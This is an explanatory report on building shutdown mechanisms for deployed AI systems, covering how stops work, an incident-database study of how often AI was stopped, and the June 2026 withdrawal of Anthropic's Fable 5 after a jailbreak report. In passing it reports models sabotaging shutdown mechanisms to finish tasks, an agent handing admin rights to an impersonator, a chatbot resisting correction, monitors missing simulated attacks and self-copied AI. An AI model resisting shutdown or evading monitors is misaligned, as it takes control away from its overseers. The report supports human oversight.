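# Designing a shutdown mechanism for deployed AI systems that people can and will use

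## What a shutdown mechanism has to do

A shutdown mechanism for an AI system is the set of technical controls, powers and procedures by which people can slow, restrict or halt the system once it is in use. It is popularly called a "kill switch", as in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026. In this report, a "stop" means any use of the mechanism. Stops range from suspending one account to a full shutdown, which halts every running copy of the system.

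The popular name "kill switch" suggests one device and one decisive act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that this picture misleads lawmakers. A stop needs equipment that somebody can halt, a person with the authority to halt it, evidence that justifies doing so, and a rule about whose knowledge of the danger counts.

### How a deployed model runs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. To serve many users at once, a company loads the same weights onto many machines, and one of these identical copies answers each question. Switching off one machine achieves little, because the next question goes to another.

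Each running copy of a model has a developer, which trained the model, a host, which owns the computers it runs on, and a deployer, such as a bank or a clinic, which puts it to use. One company may fill all three roles. Anyone else who has the weights and enough computing power can also run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot count the copies or halt them.

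*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference of AI scientists, uses "model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "system" for the whole product around it, including its user interface and content filters. The distinction matters most for an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools and accounts with little human involvement. When a user asks an agent to send an email, the model only produces a request, and ordinary software, which holds the password to the email account, sends the email. Perez points out that someone can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection. However, halting the agent does not cancel tasks it has already scheduled or recall instructions it has already sent, such as a payment order.

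Powerful AI systems have no single off switch. They run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Perez adds that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system.

Whether an AI system will accept being stopped is a separate, open research problem. Perez cites experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A sound mechanism does not depend on the model's cooperation, because it works through credentials, connections and machines that the model cannot alter.

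### From notice to restart

Every stop has to go through the same steps. Somebody notices a danger, somebody decides that it warrants a stop, an order goes out, somebody or something carries it out, and somebody confirms that it worked. Eventually the system restarts or its owner retires it.

Noticing depends on a trigger, the evidence or event that permits or requires a stop. Some failures have no obvious trigger. In one scenario that Perez describes, an office assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step would justify intervention. Automated monitoring helps, but it is uncertain how much. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight.

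People who notice a danger may still not decide to act. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Trained people hesitate too. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing approach that becomes unstable, but according to Perez they do so in only about 3 percent of cases. Anyone deciding whether to stop a system risks either a false stop, when there was no danger, or a missed stop, when there was danger and nobody halted it. To try to prevent hesitation, OpenAI now requires responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports.

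A shutdown order needs a sender with authority and a recipient who can act on it. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intrusion and stopped it at its own end without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face had nobody to ask to halt them. A mechanism also fails if anyone can give the order. In one documented test, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

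The part of the mechanism that carries out the order is most like a switch. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Another design uses a lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it. The system stops if no renewal arrives, so a broken connection cannot keep it running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed something close to this, with AI chips that would not work without a valid authorisation. Either design can fail if the system acts too quickly. A trading agent, for instance, may liquidate a portfolio before its owner has read the confirmations.

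To confirm a stop, somebody has to check the copies, the queue of unfinished tasks, and whatever depended on the system. The aim is a safe state, in which the halted system and its dependents do no further harm. Reaching that state needs its own step because a halt can itself be dangerous. In a chemical plant, for example, an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process was holding in check. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants are still down, and the water supply takes days to recover.

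Restart is mostly an afterthought in the law. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. A manager who doesn't know how or when the service would return has to treat every stop as possibly permanent, and will probably wait longer before ordering one.

The links multiply, which is why one weak link does so much damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five links before restart holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The stop then succeeds with probability

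0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If engineers now make the switch itself perfect and leave the rest alone, the figure rises only to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If any link fails every time, the product is zero. (Real failures tend to cluster, since one network outage can blind the monitor and block the order together, so the multiplication is somewhat too gloomy. The lesson about where to spend effort survives.)

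### Three criteria

A mechanism can have every link in place and still sit unused. Three criteria decide how much protection it gives.

Using the mechanism should cause little disruption. A stop disrupts the work of everyone who relies on the system, and how much depends heavily on the fallback that takes over, such as an older model, simpler software or people.

A shutdown mechanism should be acceptable to use. The people who can shut a system down must be willing and permitted to do so, and those affected must be able to tolerate someone having that power.

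A shutdown mechanism should also be available in as many circumstances as possible. Coverage measures this as the share of copies, places and circumstances in which a stop works.

An invented but ordinary case shows how these requirements conflict. A company with 40 dental clinics uses an agent to answer the phone, move appointments and send reminders. A software firm sells the same agent to 600 other businesses, and the agent runs on a model from a developer with millions of users. One Monday the agent starts cancelling appointments nobody asked it to cancel.

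A clinic manager can suspend the agent's access to her own calendar. This takes up a receptionist's morning and alarms nobody, but the cancellations continue at the other 39 clinics. Head office can suspend the agent throughout the company, but then somebody has to answer the phones at all 40 clinics. The software firm can halt it for all its customers, most of whom have seen no fault and some of whom will want their money back. The developer can withdraw the model, which stops every copy on machines it controls. That also cuts off unrelated customers such as hospitals, newsrooms and foreign ministries, some of whom will wonder who else might do this to them, and for what reason.

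Each wider switch stops more copies, costs more and frightens more people. Nobody will withdraw a model from millions of users over cancelled dental appointments, so a mechanism with only the widest switch would be useless on that Monday. The lack of a narrow switch can also force a wide stop, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort its users by nationality. The usual remedy is a graduated response, a set of increasingly severe stops that people match to the danger. Its drawbacks are that each stop is another control to maintain and protect, and that if the fault lies in the model, the milder stops treat only one symptom at a time.

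A shutdown mechanism that is easy to reach is also easy to misuse. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

It can be worth giving up some coverage for a shutdown mechanism that people will actually use. As a rough guide, a switch that reaches 60 percent of copies and would be used in half of emergencies protects more than one that reaches 95 percent but would be used in only one emergency out of ten. This comparison doesn't hold where a single surviving copy could do all the harm. Partial coverage is worth little in those cases, and a designer may have to accept a switch that is expensive and unpopular.

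### Where the idea comes from

Engineers and lawyers have long experience of stopping dangerous machines, but public demands that AI companies do the same are recent. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had made voluntary promises about safety. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the promises. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, to set out in advance what it would do if it reached them and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

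The press called this a kill switch. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) used the phrase but noted that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and did not bind competitors that had not joined. Of the steps in the chain, the pledge covers triggers and part of the decision, and it has companies assign roles and responsibilities. It does not cover finding the running copies of a released model, halting them or checking that they have halted.

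California came closer that summer with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in detail the conditions for using it. The developer would also have had to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to halt the resources that a customer was using to train or run models.

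The bill defined full shutdown as ceasing to train the model and ceasing to operate the model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The developer had no duty to shut down a copy that a stranger had downloaded or stolen, so a full shutdown could leave some copies running. That limit is reasonable, since a law can hardly require a company to switch off machines it does not control.

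Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection to the bill's coverage is a reason not to rely on the bill alone, but a much weaker reason not to have a switch on the large models, unless the switch would have made people less cautious.

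*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) proposes the most ambitious shutdown mechanism. Governments would build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, on demand. Barnett and Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of AI development on its present course. They want the world to eventually use the switch for a moratorium that might last decades. For now, they ask only that humanity keep the option open, which they think people can support without sharing their estimate of the risk.

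Stopping one deployed system is a smaller job than enforcing a global moratorium. The Off Switch has to find and monitor AI chips across the world, including chips that governments would rather hide, and it has to hold for years, until researchers understand the technology well enough to resume. A stop for a single system concerns a known model with known operators. It may last an hour, and everyone expects the service to return once someone finds the fault. A person who thinks a global moratorium is mistaken or impossible can still want a malfunctioning agent halted quickly.

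The two jobs overlap in emergencies. Barnett and Scher's plan includes a stage of "acute risk mitigation", for instance against an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, but they argue that such measures are not enough without the longer halt. Several of the questions they leave open apply at either scale, including who is in the chain of command and how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real emergencies. They rate buy-in from key decision makers as the hardest part of building the Off Switch. Stopping one system requires the consent of far fewer people, and its owners can practise stopping it when ordinary faults occur.

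## How often AI has been stopped, and the June 2026 withdrawal of two models

In most publicly reported cases of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system while it was doing the harm. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, counted the stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. The May 2026 version he used held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, and 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80 percent) involved no stop.

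### Counting the stops

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. Without seeing the other's answers, each model recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez then settled the hard disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed beforehand.

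His definition of a stop excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop. The 80 percent therefore includes some systems that their owners later switched off.

Companies decided on 76 of the 241 stops themselves, the largest category. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. Regulators and governments ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, which are closest to what most people mean by a kill switch, accounted for only 32 stops, or 13 percent.

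In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, and Perez asks whether it was authority or technical capacity. Authority was missing when a system could be stopped but nobody had the legal power to require it. His example is COMPAS, software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. Technical capacity was missing when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky. No device yet existed that would have caught the error in time.

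Authority was missing in 506 cases and technical capacity in 126, but the ratio depends heavily on the kind of harm and system.

| | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
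| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row provides little evidence about how hard it is to halt the software agents that companies are now deploying. It is based on 35 incidents, and of the 30 that lacked technical capacity, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that cannot detect a lorry needs better hazard detection, whereas a software agent works through accounts and connections that somebody can usually close.

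More autonomous systems were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18 percent for non-agentic systems, 23 percent for those that assist a human decision, and 32 percent for agentic ones. With the kind of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He found only two cases in the record of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

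### How far to trust the count

The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 percent of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 percent. Some of that agreement is luck. When most incidents belong in one category, two careless coders who favour that category will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

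Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63 percent of the time by chance. It was 0.32 for feasibility. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five.

These doubts don't change the 80 percent figure much. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop, and the share rises to about 86 percent if the contested cases are coded the other way.

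The finding that authority is usually the missing piece is much less secure. Under one of Perez's coding rules, harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, automatically counts as a lack of authority. The rule appears in both models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80 percent to about 41 percent. Perez's own test reverses only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and the share falls to between 68 and 77 percent. Whether these cases lack authority depends on what one thinks would stop a deepfake. Perez has in mind a legal duty to remove it, but he also notes that nobody can yet reliably screen such content before it spreads. A reader who gives that more weight would classify these cases as technical gaps.

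The database holds incidents that somebody reported publicly, largely in the press, and half of them date from 2024 or later. An engineer who notices a fault and halts the system within a minute rarely makes the news. The 80 percent therefore describes only failures that became public, and it is not an estimate of how often people fail to stop faulty AI. When someone did interrupt one of these public failures, it was usually an institution.

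Government orders are a small part of this record. A month after Perez's snapshot, the US government issued one against a model that had been on sale for three days. Reporters have reconstructed what happened almost hour by hour.

### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and only a small group of trusted organisations received it, for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. The US government had helped to test these safeguards. It did not object to the release, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being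 diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials. Its researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning they could word requests so that the model's safeguards failed. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

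The accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m., Washington time, in which the company was told to take down both versions within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left both versions running.

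At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it gave access without one. The rule also covered its own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central passage. The order took effect immediately, unlike the earlier ultimatum, which had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

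The order depended on nationality, which is much harder to check than location. A company can block most connections from France, but it can't easily tell that a customer in Chicago is French. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call.

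The government may have intended the worldwide withdrawal, rather than causing it by accident with a badly aimed order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, the government would still have wanted the models off even if a perfect nationality check had satisfied the letter.

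### The return

Anthropic's engineers began meeting officials, first by video and then in Washington. The company believed it had already dealt with the problem. The same US official told Axios that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that his letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after it was withdrawn.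 The versions hosted on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow as quickly as possible.

The main technical condition was a new classifier. Anthropic trained it to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the new classifier, more harmless coding requests are blocked than before. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a second consideration, Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for future releases. The company has since promised officials computing power for their tests and early access to its most capable models.

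Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence and kept the restriction in force "until further notice". To learn what would end the suspension, Anthropic had to offer fixes and see whether the agencies accepted them. Perez points out that access still returned in stages and based on evidence, the kind of orderly restart he found missing from the law.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

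Lutnick's formal reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw. He did not give the facts behind this claim.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Press reports added other motives. Nolan (2026) lists a concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and Semafor describes unease that one of the organisations with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean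 telecoms company, was too close to China. Officials also resented Anthropic's manner, and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) they complain that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

These worries call for different remedies, since a classifier that blocks a jailbreak cannot vet a telecoms company or address complaints about manners. The government lifted the controls once it had accepted the new classifier, which suggests that the jailbreak was its main concern, though Anthropic's promises about future releases may also have mattered.

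Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The method had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

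The company ran the tests itself, but it had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The government's best reply is that the same method might have drawn more out of a stronger model than Amazon's examples show. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. Anthropic answers that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the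 new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's second objection is that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would, as a general rule, halt nearly all new models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. This seems correct if the jailbreak alone was the trigger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it was not, and that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

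The withdrawal may have been a false stop. Nobody has publicly shown that the jailbreak led to any harm, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it gave attackers little help. But on the Friday afternoon, officials had a worrying report, less than a day old, from a company with strong financial reasons to protect Anthropic. Checking it properly took much of the next two weeks. A short pause while somebody checked the report would have been easier to defend than leaving the model up or withdrawing it until further notice.

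### The legal basis

An executive order from earlier that month had not authorised any compulsory licensing of new models, so the government relied on export law instead. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the withdrawal three days after it happened, before the letter was public. He thought the government plausibly had the legal authority, but found the facts unclear.

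The Export Administration Regulations govern technical information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein knows of no earlier case of export controls restricting access to an AI model.

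It is hard to say what Anthropic was exporting. The clearest candidate is the weights, since they are the technology itself, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would therefore affect foreign employees but not ordinary users, and it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Another candidate is the model's output. Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology, but banning all foreign use on that basis makes sense only if the safeguards cannot be trusted to withhold such instructions, which was the point in dispute. The broadest reading is that using the model from abroad is itself an export. Export law has not traditionally treated online software that way, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the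 existing law was inadequate.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It took the form that Rozenshtein had expected, but its legal basis surprised commentators. Lutnick had cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this choice odd because the order covered every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the worry about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

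A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the order set aside. Members of Congress asked in a letter what the order's factual basis was and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the statute prescribes for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

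### Coverage, disruption and acceptability

The withdrawal had very good coverage. By late on the day of the order, Anthropic had disabled both models everywhere it offered them. It could do this because only Anthropic and its hosts had the weights, whereas the developer of an open-weight model releases them to the public. But the withdrawal also affected many people the order did not name, especially American citizens who used Fable 5.

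It is hard to say how much disruption this caused, because Anthropic's statements give no count of the users or businesses that lost access, and no independent count has turned up. Anthropic describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is probably everyone who could have used Fable 5, and far fewer are likely to have tried it in three days. The disruption must have been limited by the fact that Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers had a fallback, and hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around a product released that Tuesday. Those who relied on Mythos 5 to defend their networks probably lost more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be a much harder test of a shutdown.

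A narrower stop might have been possible. Fable 5 already diverted risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic could perhaps have broadened the classifiers for a few days to catch any request to look for flaws in code. That would have inconvenienced programmers without affecting other users. None of the published accounts mentions such an offer, and officials who wanted the models offline might have refused it.

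Acceptability was the weak point. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that it had received no specific evidence and that there was no settled procedure. It did not object to the power itself. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that governments should be able to block a model that independent assessment shows to be too dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

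Anthropic's history with the administration also gave people grounds to suspect that the export order was retaliation, though Rozenshtein does not claim it was. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes how the order added to existing worries abroad about depending on decisions made in Washington.

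Other developers took note of the letter. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI held back the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, though it had received no order. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest.

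## Listing every place where the system runs

Fable 5 was easy to withdraw because so few companies held copies of it. Many systems are more widely distributed. A model that sells well may soon run in clouds its developer does not own, on customers' servers, and on networks the developer cannot reach. The first step in designing a shutdown mechanism is therefore to list every place where copies run, who holds the weights there, who can stop the copies, and how long that takes.

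The table gives a starting list. The times are rough estimates for a working day, counted from when somebody with authority gives the order.

| Where copies run | Who holds the weights | Who can stop them | How fast | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Minutes to hours | Tasks that agents have already started |
| Resale through a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Hours | Copies in regions or products that the request left out |
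| Customer's own servers | Customer | Customer's administrators | Hours to weeks | Backups and test copies |
| Isolated government network | Government or its contractor | Government | Hours to months | Everything, if the government declines |
| Phones, cars and other devices | Owner of the device | Owner, or manufacturer through an update | Days to months | Devices that are offline or never update |
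| Open weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Each host or user separately | Hours at large hosts | Private copies and modified versions |
| Stolen or escaped copies | A thief, or someone whose machine was hacked | Whoever finds the machine | Unknown | Every copy that nobody has found |

### Copies that companies host

A developer may offer the same model through a public app, a paid API for other companies' software, and tools for its own staff. Shutting down the app leaves the other two running, so the list needs a separate entry for all three.

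When a developer sells its model through a cloud company, the cloud company controls the off switch there. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns, one per developer in each region, and that the developers cannot access these accounts. If Amazon hosted Fable 5 this way, Amazon's staff must have switched it off on Bedrock. An inventory should therefore list every region separately and name the person at the cloud company who can shut the system down there.

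The same arrangement keeps the developer from seeing Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers, so the developer could watch its own service closely and still miss an attacker who rents the model from Amazon. Amazon does its own monitoring and may in some cases suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon can therefore cut off a single dangerous customer without shutting down the model for others, which the developer cannot do.

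Cloud companies' customers also build the model into their own products. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Fable 5 disappeared from Bedrock, Microsoft's cloud, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and other products at the same time. Sessions already under way began to fail, while new requests quietly went to a fallback model. The fallback is convenient for users, but it means that someone who tests the stop by typing a question will get an answer whether or not the stop worked. The test therefore has to establish which model answered.

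### Copies on other people's machines

Some customers, such as banks with strict rules about data, may insist on running a model on their own servers. Once the developer has delivered the weights, it typically can't shut the model down itself and has to rely on its contract with the customer. It can withdraw the licence, go to court or ask the customer to stop. A willing customer can halt its main copy within minutes of the right administrator hearing about the problem, but it can easily forget copies at a backup site or on an old test machine. The contract can at least require customers to report every copy and name someone to call.

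On an isolated government network, the developer may be unable to act. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform cleared up to the "secret" level and run by Palantir, a defence software company. According to Scientific American, this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. Anthropic says it has also supplied the National Laboratories and built custom models for national security customers.

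These copies became the subject of a lawsuit after Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military uses of Claude. The government argued that Anthropic could disrupt operations by cutting off access or sending harmful updates. An Anthropic executive replied that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and can update the model only if the government and its cloud provider approve (AI News, *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). In April 2026 the company told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). It also said that it has no visibility into the technology after deployment (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The government no longer contends that Anthropic has such access.

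The arrangement that reassured the customer would worry a safety engineer, because if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in one of these copies, it could only warn the Pentagon, offer a corrected version and wait for the Pentagon to act. The inventory should name the government as the only party able to act and record that the developer doesn't know how many copies exist.

A customer with full control over a system can still take a long time to stop using it. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its work earlier in 2026 and was still doing so in late September, when an appeals court upheld its right to remove it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Presumably most of that time goes into replacing the model in people's work, since switching off a server is quick. An inventory should state separately how long it would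 take to halt the copies and how long people would need to be able to work without them.

Devices raise a different difficulty because there are so many of them. A manufacturer can send an update that disables the model on a phone, but the update arrives only when the phone is connected, and some owners will refuse it. Suppose that ten million phones carry a model and that each week half of the phones still running it install the update. After four weeks, 625,000 phones, or one in 16, still run the model. In practice, the number would probably fall more slowly after that, since the owners who have not updated by then are the least likely to do so.

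Stolen copies are even harder to list. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If the thief runs the model on a rented machine under a false name, the host can stop it once somebody identifies it. A copy on the thief's own hardware is much harder to find.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need to find every place where a system runs, starting with the location of the chips. They rate each tool's technical readiness as high, medium or low, where low means that it lacks even a working prototype. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors rates high. Chips that report their own location rate low, as do models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. Protecting the weights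 from theft rates medium. These are the researchers' own preliminary estimates, but they suggest that money is better spent on guarding the weights than on hunting for them after a theft.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. The developer can delete its download page, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove the file, but this only slows new downloads. People who already have the weights keep them. They can retrain the model slightly and publish the result under another name, so a search for the original name won't find it.

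Some customers want this permanence. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers cannot lose it overnight because of a letter from the US government. The hospital can still halt its own copies at any time, so for an ordinary malfunction its shutdown mechanism may be as good as any other customer's. The open release matters when someone wants to stop copies that their owners want to keep running.

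Even then, much control may remain. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model does not let everyone use its abilities on a large scale. Running it for many users takes specialised computing power, which usually sits in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford. The owners of those clusters are few enough to contact, and governments can give them orders.

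A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. A hobbyist would need 32 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each to hold it. A single server with eight data-centre chips of 141 gigabytes each could hold it with a little room to spare. Such a server is expensive, but a small company could buy one. It could serve only a limited number of people at once, so a business with millions of users would need a great many of them.

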